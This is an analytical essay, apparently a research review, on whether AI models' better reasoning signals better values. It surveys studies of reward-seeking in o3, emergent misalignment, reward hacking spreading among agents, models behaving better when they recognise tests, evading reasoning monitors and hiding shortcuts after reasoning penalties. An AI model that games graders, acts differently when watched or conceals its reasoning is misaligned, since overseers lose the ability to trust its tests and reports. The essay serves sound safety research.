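A model that starts with mostly good answers has more answers to spoil than to fix. GPT-4o got 84.7% of Kim and Flanigan's factual questions right at first. If helpful and misleading notes are equally common, it fixes 20.9% of its wrong answers (f) and spoils 6.4% of its right ones (s). Only about 37% of its changes are then improvements, even though it was the most selective of the nine models. To pass 50%, it would have to be more than five and a half times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

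Kaplan's model seems to have done something like this by its own reasoning. In the version trained on correct advice, the share of good answers about self-interest rose from 84.4% with no reasoning to 96.7% with long reasoning. Most of the changes must have been improvements, even though most of the first answers were already good.

In general, a change of mind after more thought is no more likely to improve a model's values than to leave them the same or make them worse. The direction of the change varied with the model's training, the task and what other people had told it. Reasoning can also make preferences more consistent, as it did in the GPT-5.4 models, but consistent preferences may be bad.

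A user can sometimes tell the cases apart by looking at what the reasoning added. A fact that anyone can check, such as the discharge letter in the nurse's case, is a good reason to accept a new answer, but a remark that "experts agree" or a decision that the chatbot's job is to protect the hospital's interests is not. This check can fail because the reasoning a model writes down is not always what produced its answer.

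## Training experiments that separate capability from values

Researchers who control a model's training have two ways to test whether better reasoning is evidence of better values. They can make a model more capable without training its values directly, and see whether its values improve. They can also keep its capability roughly constant, and see how much other changes in training affect its values. If better reasoning were the main cause of better values, the first experiment should usually produce better-behaved models and the second only small changes in values.

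### Small reasoning models and ordinary chat models

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same family and size, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Developers had made the reasoning models in three ways: by training on worked examples, by rewarding correct answers, and by distillation, which trains a small model to copy a stronger one. The average score on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, but accuracy on moral questions fell from 59.1% to 25.7% and protection of private data fell from 77.6% to 17.3%.

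These numbers come from different groups of models. The mathematics average covers three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of which did worse than the chat model. The figures for moral questions and private data come only from models trained on worked examples, the figure for stereotyping comes from models trained with rewards, and the figure for refusing harmful requests comes from distilled models. If the summary had used the distilled models for private data, it would have shown protection rising to 94.9%.

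It is more informative to put the smallest models side by side, since they are the only ones with mathematics scores:

| | Chat model | Rewards (DeepScaleR) | Worked examples (s1.1) | Distillation (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 score | 49.8% | 87.2% | 42.4% | 82.8% |
| Toxicity of writing (0 to 100) | 11.9 | 23.6 | 40.4 | 23.3 |
| Stereotyped replies | 16.0% | 43.0% | 15.6% | 39.0% |
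| Private details leaked | 42.2% | 6.4% | 88.0% | 4.6% |
| Moral questions left unanswered | 0% | 46.4% | 100% | 49.8% |

The two models that were much better at mathematics wrote more toxic text and agreed with far more stereotypes, but they leaked much less private information. The model that was worse at mathematics was the most toxic and leaked the most private information. The results also depended on size, as the distilled models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters were less toxic than the chat models of the same size and no more likely to agree with stereotypes under neutral instructions.

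It is also unclear whether the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek built these distilled models from versions of Qwen and Llama without chat training, and DeepScaleR's developers started from DeepSeek's distilled model, which may be why those two columns look so alike. Some of these models' bad behaviour may come from the lack of chat training rather than from reasoning training weakening good habits. The same doubt applies to the study's reported fall in refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 20%, because it compares chat models with distilled ones.

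The drop in moral accuracy is the least reliable result. Models trained on worked examples left 82.7% of the moral questions unanswered. Kini and colleagues call these refusals but give no rule for identifying one, and they appear to have calculated accuracy only on the questions a model answered. The smallest model answered none of its 1,000 questions, so it has no accuracy score. The percentages for the other two imply that one answered 277 questions and got 54 right, and the other answered 241 and got 77 right:

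(54 / 277 + 77 / 241) / 2 ≈ 25.7%

The published figure therefore rests on 518 answers from two models whose mathematics nobody reports having tested.

Many of the apparent refusals may have been formatting failures. The instructions asked for exactly "wrong" or "not wrong", and a model that reasons at length can easily fail to finish with those words. The smallest model answered every question once the researchers showed it five examples, but the two larger ones still skipped most questions, so formatting can't be the whole explanation. Another reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, skipped almost no questions, but its accuracy rose from 37% to 88% when it saw examples. Five examples are unlikely to have taught it that much about right and wrong, so the test was probably measuring how well it understood the format.

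Kini and colleagues also measured drift, the distance between a reasoning model's probabilities and the chat model's, and found that the models that drifted furthest often behaved worst. Drift is a sensible warning sign, but it measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change is for the better. The distilled models, for example, protected private data better after drifting. The study gives good reason to retest a model's conduct after reasoning training, but it doesn't establish that better reasoning makes conduct worse.

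### Successive versions of o3

A closer test follows one model through one training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training had taught OpenAI's o3 to do what its developers intended or whatever its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, would reward. These two dispositions produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

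The researchers separated the preferences of OpenAI's graders from those of its leaders by changing what the model believed about them. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the graders rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while the leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cared only about what the leaders wanted should keep the promise more often after reading the first set.

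They repeated this with versions of o3 saved at different points in a run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

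More training of this kind made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. A tester could easily miss this change. If both versions believed that graders reward honesty, broken promises would fall from 24% in the earlier version to 9% in the later one, and the later one would look more trustworthy.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the later version had simply become better at absorbing documents. The documents concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later versions increasingly followed the style the documents said the grader preferred over the one users or developers preferred. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, their effect changed comparatively little between versions. So the versions differed mainly in how much weight they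 gave to graders.

The trend varied from test to test. The result shows what long capability training can do when nothing counteracts it, but it does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training. In a second experiment, the researchers compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one.

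### How a reward spreads traits it does not mention

Nobody rewarded o3 for caring about graders. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how such side effects can arise, using an equation that the geneticist George Price developed to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

where z is how strongly an answer shows some trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's weight, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of the two tend to go together.

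Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them correct. It boasts in 30 of the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones. Training then doubles the weight of every correct solution and ignores the boasting. The share of boastful solutions rises from 50% to

(30 × 2 + 20 × 1) / (50 × 2 + 50 × 1) = 80 / 150 ≈ 53%

and it would keep rising over further rounds if boasting continued to accompany correct answers. If the model had boasted more often in its wrong solutions, the same training would have made it more modest. A simple simulation in the paper behaved in just this way. The trait rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively, though the reward depended only on quality. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread at all.

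Training for capability can therefore change a model's values without the model learning anything about right and wrong through better reasoning. How they change depends on which traits happen to accompany success in the model's own attempts. Training will reinforce careful reporting if careful reports tend to accompany programs that work, but it will reinforce tampering with the tests if that is a common way to pass them.

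Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, predict that when the total amount of training stays the same, a greater variety of environments favours strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 training tasks all come from one environment, a trick that works only there could earn a reward 1,000 times. If they come from 100 environments with ten tasks each, each such trick could earn a reward only ten times, but working out what the grader wants could still earn one 1,000 times. Højmark and colleagues expect this habit to spread for much the same reason. By the same reasoning, variety should also favour good habits that work everywhere, such as checking one's answers or reading instructions closely.

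Rewards for finishing tasks could also undo earlier lessons in good conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers an agent that has learned from people when to put good conduct ahead of its task. The agent then practises in an environment that rewards only task completion, and each round pushes it back towards the task. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent follows whichever option has earned more rewards so far. If people have rewarded good conduct 900 times and putting the task first 100 times, it takes 800 task-only rewards to bring the two level. With ten times as many rewards from people, it takes 8,000. On this account, good conduct survives later training if the earlier lessons were extensive enough, whether or not the agent has become more intelligent.

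### Changing opinions without changing ability

The opposite experiment needs models that differ in their values but not in their ability. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made such models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took American survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and generated 25 rewordings of each question they used for training. They then built eleven collections of examples, in which the share of answers matching the second group's majority view rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while the rest matched the first group's.

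They trained three models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters on these collections, using five sequences of training methods. To measure the result, they counted how often a model's answers matched each group's majority:

agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A model that matches the Democratic majority on 150 questions and the Republican majority on 50 has an agreement score with Democrats of 0.75. If 60% of its training answers were Democratic, it has exaggerated the imbalance by 0.15.

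All five sequences exaggerated imbalances of this kind on questions that the training covered. On other questions the models leaned in the same direction, but less strongly. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead of counting only a model's most probable answer, a method that would turn a 60% preference into a certainty.

When the models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration mostly disappeared, and their answers roughly matched the proportions in the training examples. Reasoning did not lead the models to a common view. A model trained on examples that were 90% Republican was still heavily Republican.

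After training, eleven versions of one Llama model, one for each collection, had Democratic agreement scores that covered almost the full range, from 0.00 to 0.99. Their scores on eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and following instructions showed no systematic relationship with the mixture of opinions, although the training lowered most models' scores on some of these tests whichever opinions it contained. A model's training examples would therefore have been a very good predictor of its political leaning, and its test scores a poor one.

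"Opinions" may be too strong a word, though. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, the effect of the training usually reversed too. The models had partly learned to choose particular numbers for particular questions, whatever the numbers stood for. Labeling the answers with letters instead of numbers also weakened the effect. So the experiment is excellent evidence that training can change how a model answers without changing its ability, but weaker evidence that the training changed anything as deep as a person's politics.

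Bhatia and colleagues found that two collections of examples moved models' stances on immigration in different directions, and that the training method also matters. They created 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They then tested three common methods of training a small Llama model to prefer the supporting answers, using the same pairs for each. One method raised the model's support on immigration questions by 53 percentage points and another raised it by 15. The third, which penalises moving away from the starting model, did not raise it.

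With two popular sets of preference data, the changes were usually smaller, because the answers people preferred and rejected tended to take similar positions. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems a little too strong because one method still raised support on climate questions by 27 points.

### Values that travel with mathematics

Liu and colleagues also found that values can change during training that seems to concern only ability. Developers often use one model's answers to train a smaller one. The researchers had teacher models with opposite leanings each answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a general knowledge exam or a set of school mathematics problems. They then gave the opinion survey to smaller models trained on those answers.

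In every comparison, the student models leaned towards their own teacher's side, even when they had seen only answers to mathematics problems. The teachers had partly learned to pick certain numbers, so the students may have inherited some of that habit along with any opinions. Either way, the mathematics problems gave the students no good reason to change their opinions. A company that used such answers to improve a chatbot's mathematics could change its views at the same time. Users would then see better reasoning alongside different views, the pattern that leads people to infer better values from better reasoning.

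A model's current answers also do not show how firmly it holds its new values. Some of Liu and colleagues' models leaned Republican after each of two training stages, while others leaned Democratic at first and switched in the second stage. When the researchers scaled back the parameter changes from the second stage, an average of 48% of answers switched sides in the models that had changed leaning, compared with 0% in the consistently Republican models.

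### Compassion for animals

People might agree more readily that a change is for the worse when a model loses concern for suffering. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a Llama model that had already learned from 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of helpful answers to general requests and another on 5,000 programming examples, with the same settings for both. Then they scored each on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals:

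| Training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 60.2% |
| Programming examples | 65.2% |
| Helpfulness examples | 35.7% |

Training on programming raised the model's compassion score by five points, which could easily be chance. Helpfulness training lowered it by 24.5 points. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness examples compete with the earlier training because both concern how to talk to people, while programming has little in common with it. They also think helpfulness training may encourage the model to agree with users, who seldom ask about animals and may not want to hear about them.

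But the helpful model may have become worse at answering questions in general. Its score on the test's control questions fell by 33 points, and it did worse on English questions about other moral problems. If the helpfulness examples taught it to give short answers, it would also have had less room to mention animals. One AI model did all the scoring, and the researchers did not test the models' mathematics or programming, so nobody knows how much their ability changed.

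The contrast between the two subjects also depends on the method. When the researchers trained with rewards instead of examples and tested in several languages, the model trained on programming scored 30.3% for compassion and the model trained on helpfulness scored 15.4%. The original model's results imply a score of about 44% on the same questions, so programming training also reduced compassion, though much less than helpfulness training did.

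### Narrow training and bad examples from teammates

Some experiments change a model's values by training it on one narrow task. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model did not show this broad misconduct. The code was insecure in both experiments, so practice at writing it can't explain the difference. The model seems to have learned something from whether the user had asked for the flaws.

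Højmark and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which training a model to cheat for rewards also increased its misconduct on unrelated tasks. Seawell and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten harmful examples, chosen for the purpose, were enough to undo a model's safety training. So few examples seem unlikely to have done this by making the model more or less intelligent.

Conduct can change without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested agents built on leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The models' parameters stayed the same, so neither their underlying ability nor their standing dispositions can have changed. They were presumably already disposed to cheat when others got away with it, but testing them alone did not reveal this.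 The change was therefore in conduct, not in values. An apparent improvement between two versions of a model could likewise come from a difference in which other agents, if any, were present during testing.

### What best explains a change in values

These experiments separate capability from values in both directions. Training for capability made o3 more responsive to its grader, and reasoning models were better than chat models in some ways and worse in others. Training on different opinions moved Llama from one political side to the other with no matching change in ability. When a new model reasons better and has different values, its training examples and rewards are therefore a better first explanation of the new values than its reasoning.

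This does not rule out some contribution from reasoning, because Liu and colleagues varied the opinions in the training examples as widely as possible but did not vary reasoning ability. If a commercial update greatly improved reasoning but barely changed the opinions in its training examples, reasoning might account for more of the change in values. But these experiments give no sign that better reasoning would consistently improve values.

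A defender of the inference could reply that most of this evidence comes from small models or from training that no sensible company would use. Both points are fair. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to notice that two of its answers conflict, and no company wants a chatbot that sabotages its users' code. A more capable model, trained with ordinary care, might reflect on what it had learned and discard the bad parts.

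The evidence from larger models is mixed, but it doesn't justify inferring better values from better reasoning. Højmark and colleagues' experiment used o3, a large reasoning model, and the capability training was not designed to corrupt it. In the Gemini experiment mentioned earlier, from Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the versions that skipped the later stages of training behaved much like the released ones. This was true even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the larger models in these studies, and for responses to 50,000 real user prompts. If the later stages made Gemini better at solving problems, as such stages usually do, its capability increased while its conduct stayed roughly the same.

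The Gemini and o3 results may be compatible. Google's tests measured how often a model misbehaved, while Højmark and colleagues measured whether its behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. A model could become much more sensitive to graders without misbehaving more often on tests that reward good behaviour. The two companies also trained their models differently.

Even when training examples cause a bad trait, developers may not be able to find the ones responsible. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing examples that show an undesirable trait often works surprisingly badly. One trait it studied was a willingness to blackmail someone in an artificial test scenario. Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment suggests that this may be because a trait can pass through examples that do not visibly contain it.

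### Training that improved conduct

Some training improves behaviour, and reasoning can contribute to the improvement. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught o3 to read and reason about a set of principles against deception before it acted. The rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is probably the closest that training in ethical reasoning has come to success. It involved a capable model, and a much weaker one might not have been able to apply the principles to unfamiliar cases.

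But the researchers chose the principles. A capable model could presumably learn to reason just as carefully from a document that told it to protect its maker's profits. Greater capability may make this kind of training more effective, but what the training teaches determines whether the result is good. Højmark and colleagues add that when the model was more aware of its graders during training, the improvement carried over less well to new situations, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what graders like to see.

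Good examples can also improve a model's behaviour without explicit moral argument. Besides Anthropic's training on stories about admirable AIs, Seawell and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and others in which adding text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's early training cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the benefit. As in the experiments that made models worse, the researchers changed the model's behaviour by changing what it read.

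The most favourable result for the inference comes from Seawell and colleagues' programming examples. After training on these examples, which had nothing to do with ethics, the model's score on English questions about difficult moral problems rose from 58.0% to 71.9%. Learning to work through a program may have helped it lay out the considerations on each side of a moral question. In English, it scored 25.5 points higher than the model trained on helpfulness, but this advantage vanished when the researchers added questions in Malay and Hindi. This was partly because the model trained on programming replied in Hindi more often when asked in Hindi, and both models wrote worse answers in that language. The test also scored what the model wrote about moral problems, so the model may have gained moral knowledge or become better at explaining itself without any change in what it would do.

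## How much a capable model's good moral answers prove

When training on programming examples improved a model's answers to difficult moral questions, the gain could have come from better values or just from better explanations. The same doubt applies to any good moral answer, and it becomes more serious as models become more capable. A capable model can give answers its judges approve of, regardless of what it would do when nobody was judging. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If training has rewarded a model for answers that people like, it will tend to give them, and a more capable model will do so more reliably.

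The likelihood ratio described earlier shows how much difference this makes. Imagine a tester who puts moral questions to a weak chatbot and a strong one to find out whether each has good values. These invented figures are the chances that a chatbot's answer will satisfy the judges:

| | If its values are good | If its values are bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot | 80% | 40% | 2 |
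| Strong chatbot | 98% | 95% | 1.03 |

The strong chatbot gives better answers whatever its values are, so each good answer is weaker evidence about those values. A tester who starts out 50% confident that a chatbot has good values becomes 67% confident after one good answer from the weak chatbot, but only 51% after one from the strong chatbot. To reach 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1), the tester needs five good answers in a row from the weak chatbot, each of which doubles the odds (2^5 = 32), and 95 in a row from the strong one.

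Even 95 answers may be too few, because the calculation treats them as independent. If 95% of strong chatbots with bad values can satisfy the judges on every question, no number of good answers can raise the ratio above 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

A bad answer would be more informative than a good one. If the strong chatbot gave a bad answer, the likelihood ratio would be 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, which would lower a 50% probability that it has good values to about 29%. But a strong chatbot with bad values gives a bad answer to only one question in 20, so a test of ten questions would produce no bad answers about 60% of the time.

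Good answers are still weak evidence of good values, because well-disposed systems are more likely to give them than badly disposed ones. They are also strong evidence of moral knowledge. How weak they are as evidence about values depends on how often badly disposed systems give them, which nobody knows for commercial models.

### Training a model to argue well

Even a fairly sensible judge can approve of answers that don't reflect good judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a small Gemma model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that in each one a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The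 same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training reinforced the winners.

The model judged arguments reasonably well. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. On about a third of the pairs it gave no stable verdict, usually because its choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the arguments. On the rest it chose the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time when people's preference was strong.

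Training made the model more decisive, but its moral judgement did not improve:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on a hard dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted a user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

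Some of this is an improvement, because a verdict shouldn't depend on which option comes first. But the model mostly learned to sound as if it had reached a verdict. The reward favoured words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", more than any other feature of style the researchers measured. A reader who values firm, well-built arguments would have preferred the trained model, even though it was slightly worse at fables and no less likely to side with the narrator.

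The experiment used one small model and a few hundred training prompts, and it did not make the model more capable in general. The result is evidence that improving a model's moral arguments does not also improve its moral judgement, at least when training rewards only the arguments.

### Sophisticated reasons from models of every size

A test can also be uninformative because nearly every model passes it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's case of the man who might steal a drug for his wife. They asked the models to answer directly, reason step by step, or answer as a moral philosopher. AI judges then placed more than 600 responses on Kohlberg's six-stage scale.

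The judges put 86% of the responses at the two highest stages, those of rights and universal principles. The researchers estimate that only about 20% of people reason at those stages, and about half reason at the fourth. The models' average scores ranged from 5.00 to 6.00. Larger models scored a little higher, but size explained only 5% of the variation, and even a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 5.17. A high score on this test would hardly help anyone find any differences in values among these models.

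Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have picked up the style of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it. But an unusual distribution of stages on Kohlberg's scale doesn't show that the models have only the style. Kohlberg described how people's reasons change as they grow up. A language model learns from nursery stories and constitutional law in the same training run, and its developers then reward talk of rights and dignity, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reason like an average adult.

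The AI judges are a further weakness. The study used three, based on GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, and their average scores were close together (5.35 to 5.47). Similar averages do not show that the judges agreed on individual responses, and no human raters checked their scores. Training may have biased both the judges and the models they scored toward high-minded language. The reported counts also conflict. The summary reports that 14% of responses fell below the fifth stage, but the breakdown by model shows such responses from only two models, at about 11% each. If every model gave the same number of responses, that would be less than 2% overall.

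The study also found that some models' choices did not match their reasons. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps between the stage of their reasons and the stage the researchers assigned to their choices. But the researchers treated breaking a rule as the principled choice. In the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, nearly all the models followed the rule, and the patient's right to know would be a principled reason to follow it. Some of the mismatches may therefore not be inconsistencies.

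If the mismatches are real, they are weak evidence that more capable models have better values, because they were smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning can make a model's preferences more consistent, though a model can also match its reasons to a bad choice.

### What human judges approve of

Human judges avoid some of the problems with AI judges, but they have biases of their own. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), American adults compared ten pairs of answers about why an action was or was not wrong. University students had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4 the other, but at first the participants did not know that an AI was involved. According to the magazine The Psychologist, they rated the AI's answers as fairer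 and more trustworthy, and thought whoever wrote them was a better person.

Those participants inferred good character from well-written answers. They could not have known that no person had written half of the answers, but their judgments show how readily people make this inference. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style explains the preference. The human answers were also a fairly weak comparison, because undergraduates wrote them for a study.

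In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied how approval of an answer depends on who people think wrote it. They collected decisions and justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family. Another 153 people then said whether they agreed with each answer and guessed whether it came from a person or an AI, and were paid a small amount for each correct guess. These guesses were correct 64% of the time in the set with the older model and 71% in the set with the newer one.

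For scenarios with no moral element, participants agreed more with the human answers. For the hardest moral ones, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the AI answers, though the preference was clear only for the newer model. They were generally less likely to agree with answers they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them. Typing errors and the use of "I" affected their guesses about the source.

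So people's agreement partly depended on who they guessed had written an answer, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Garcia and colleagues suggest that newer models learn to give socially accepted answers, which may also explain why people preferred AI answers in hard cases. In the hardest scenarios, the newer model was less willing than people were to sacrifice one person to save several. Many people find that sacrifice repugnant, so a model could win their agreement just by reliably giving the popular answer.

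These models date from 2022, so the detection rates are a poor guide to current systems. But if models that old could already please people with their answers to hard moral questions, people's approval of a much stronger model's answers is unlikely to be good evidence of its values.

### Asking models to write the marking criteria

Some philosophers think researchers have underrated models' moral reasoning. Much of the dispute concerns MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each dilemma, human experts wrote criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as considering everyone the decision affects, and an AI judge checks a model's answer against each one. Leading models have scored only about 60% to 75%, which looks mediocre for systems that can do advanced mathematics.

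Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts listed what matters in a case, while the models gave an open answer, and a sensible piece of advice doesn't include every relevant consideration. So Zhu and Lazar had models write marking criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done, and measured how much of the experts' lists these covered:

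| Model | Covered by the model's own criteria | Covered by its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific under MoReBench's own instructions, which call for criteria that most good answers would meet. After AI models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

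This is good evidence that the marking lowered the original scores, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. More general criteria are easier to meet, so scores would probably have risen however good the answers were. A long list can also cover most of an expert's points without showing which ones matter most, and the coverage score doesn't penalise a model for adding irrelevant ones. In a separate comparison, the models' lists contained more than twice as many unmatched points as the experts' lists. Nearly half of the models' unmatched points concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the problem, including reminders to connect reasons to a conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations.

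Surprisingly, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either this kind of moral knowledge takes very little capability, or the test is too lenient to detect differences between models. Either way, a newer model's success at the task would be no reason to prefer its values to an older model's.

Zhu and Lazar's result weakens the charge of ventriloquism, because finding most of the points an expert would raise about a particular case takes more than general talk of dignity and rights. But it also makes a good answer weaker evidence of good values. A model that can write the marking criteria could write answers that meet them, whatever its values. Zhu and Lazar claim only that models are good at structured moral analysis. They leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons, and note that a model could write excellent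 criteria and still fail in a messier situation.

### Recognising a test

Test recognition, which researchers often call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. This ability makes it easier for the model to satisfy its judges. Artificial tests often contain clues, such as a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat. To detect recognition, evaluators search the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. This method can undercount recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

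According to OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, treats the similar scores as a bad sign, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. That worry is reasonable, but nobody knows how much recognising the tests raised either model's scores.

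Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had already found this problem with GPT-6 Astra. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI also listed test recognition as a limitation of its own results for the model.

A simple formula shows why evaluators worry. Let r be the chance that a model with bad values recognises a test, and suppose it always behaves well when it does. Let g be the chance that it behaves well anyway when it does not. Then

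P(good behaviour in the test | bad values) = r + (1 − r) × g

If g is 60%, raising r from 20% to 95% raises the chance that a model without good values behaves well from 68% to 98%. If a model with good values always behaves well, the likelihood ratio falls from 1 / 0.68 ≈ 1.47 to 1 / 0.98 ≈ 1.02. Passing the test is then almost worthless as evidence of good values, even though the test and the model's values haven't changed.

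A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model behaves differently as a result, and there is some early evidence that one leading model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

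This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, since stricter instructions reduced cheating in the computer-security tests described earlier. But other observations in the same post suggest that recognition played a part. Across a set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice has the impression that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, Fable 5.2 has become much better at avoiding recognisable traps, and its honesty has improved less than the tests suggest.

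### Penalising what a model writes

Reading a model's reasoning may not settle an evaluator's doubts about its answers, because training can change what the model writes in its reasoning without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

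To someone who read only the reasoning, the model would have seemed much more honest. The model may not have intended to hide anything. The penalty made it less likely to write certain sentences, and it is easier to stop mentioning a shortcut than to learn to do without it. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. As a similar precaution, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues applied their reward only to the part of each response that a user would see.

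The same thing could happen with moral reasoning. Suppose a developer penalised a chatbot whenever its reasoning mentioned pleasing the user. The chatbot might stop flattering people, or it might go on flattering them for reasons it no longer wrote down. Its written reasoning would look equally principled in both cases, so as the developer got better at removing bad reasons from it, their absence would become weaker evidence that the chatbot wasn't acting on them.

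### Trusting a good mathematician on ethics

Another reason to trust a capable system's moral answers is its record in other subjects. AI systems now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In November 2026, for example, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If such a system can succeed where the best mathematicians were stuck, perhaps people should also listen when it disagrees with them about ethics.

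The argument has some force, because moral questions also require careful reasoning, and a system that kept making logical mistakes would deserve less trust on them. But a record in mathematics is convincing because people can check it without relying on the system that produced it. Proof-checking programs such as Lean test every step of a proof mechanically, so a persuasive style cannot help a false step pass.

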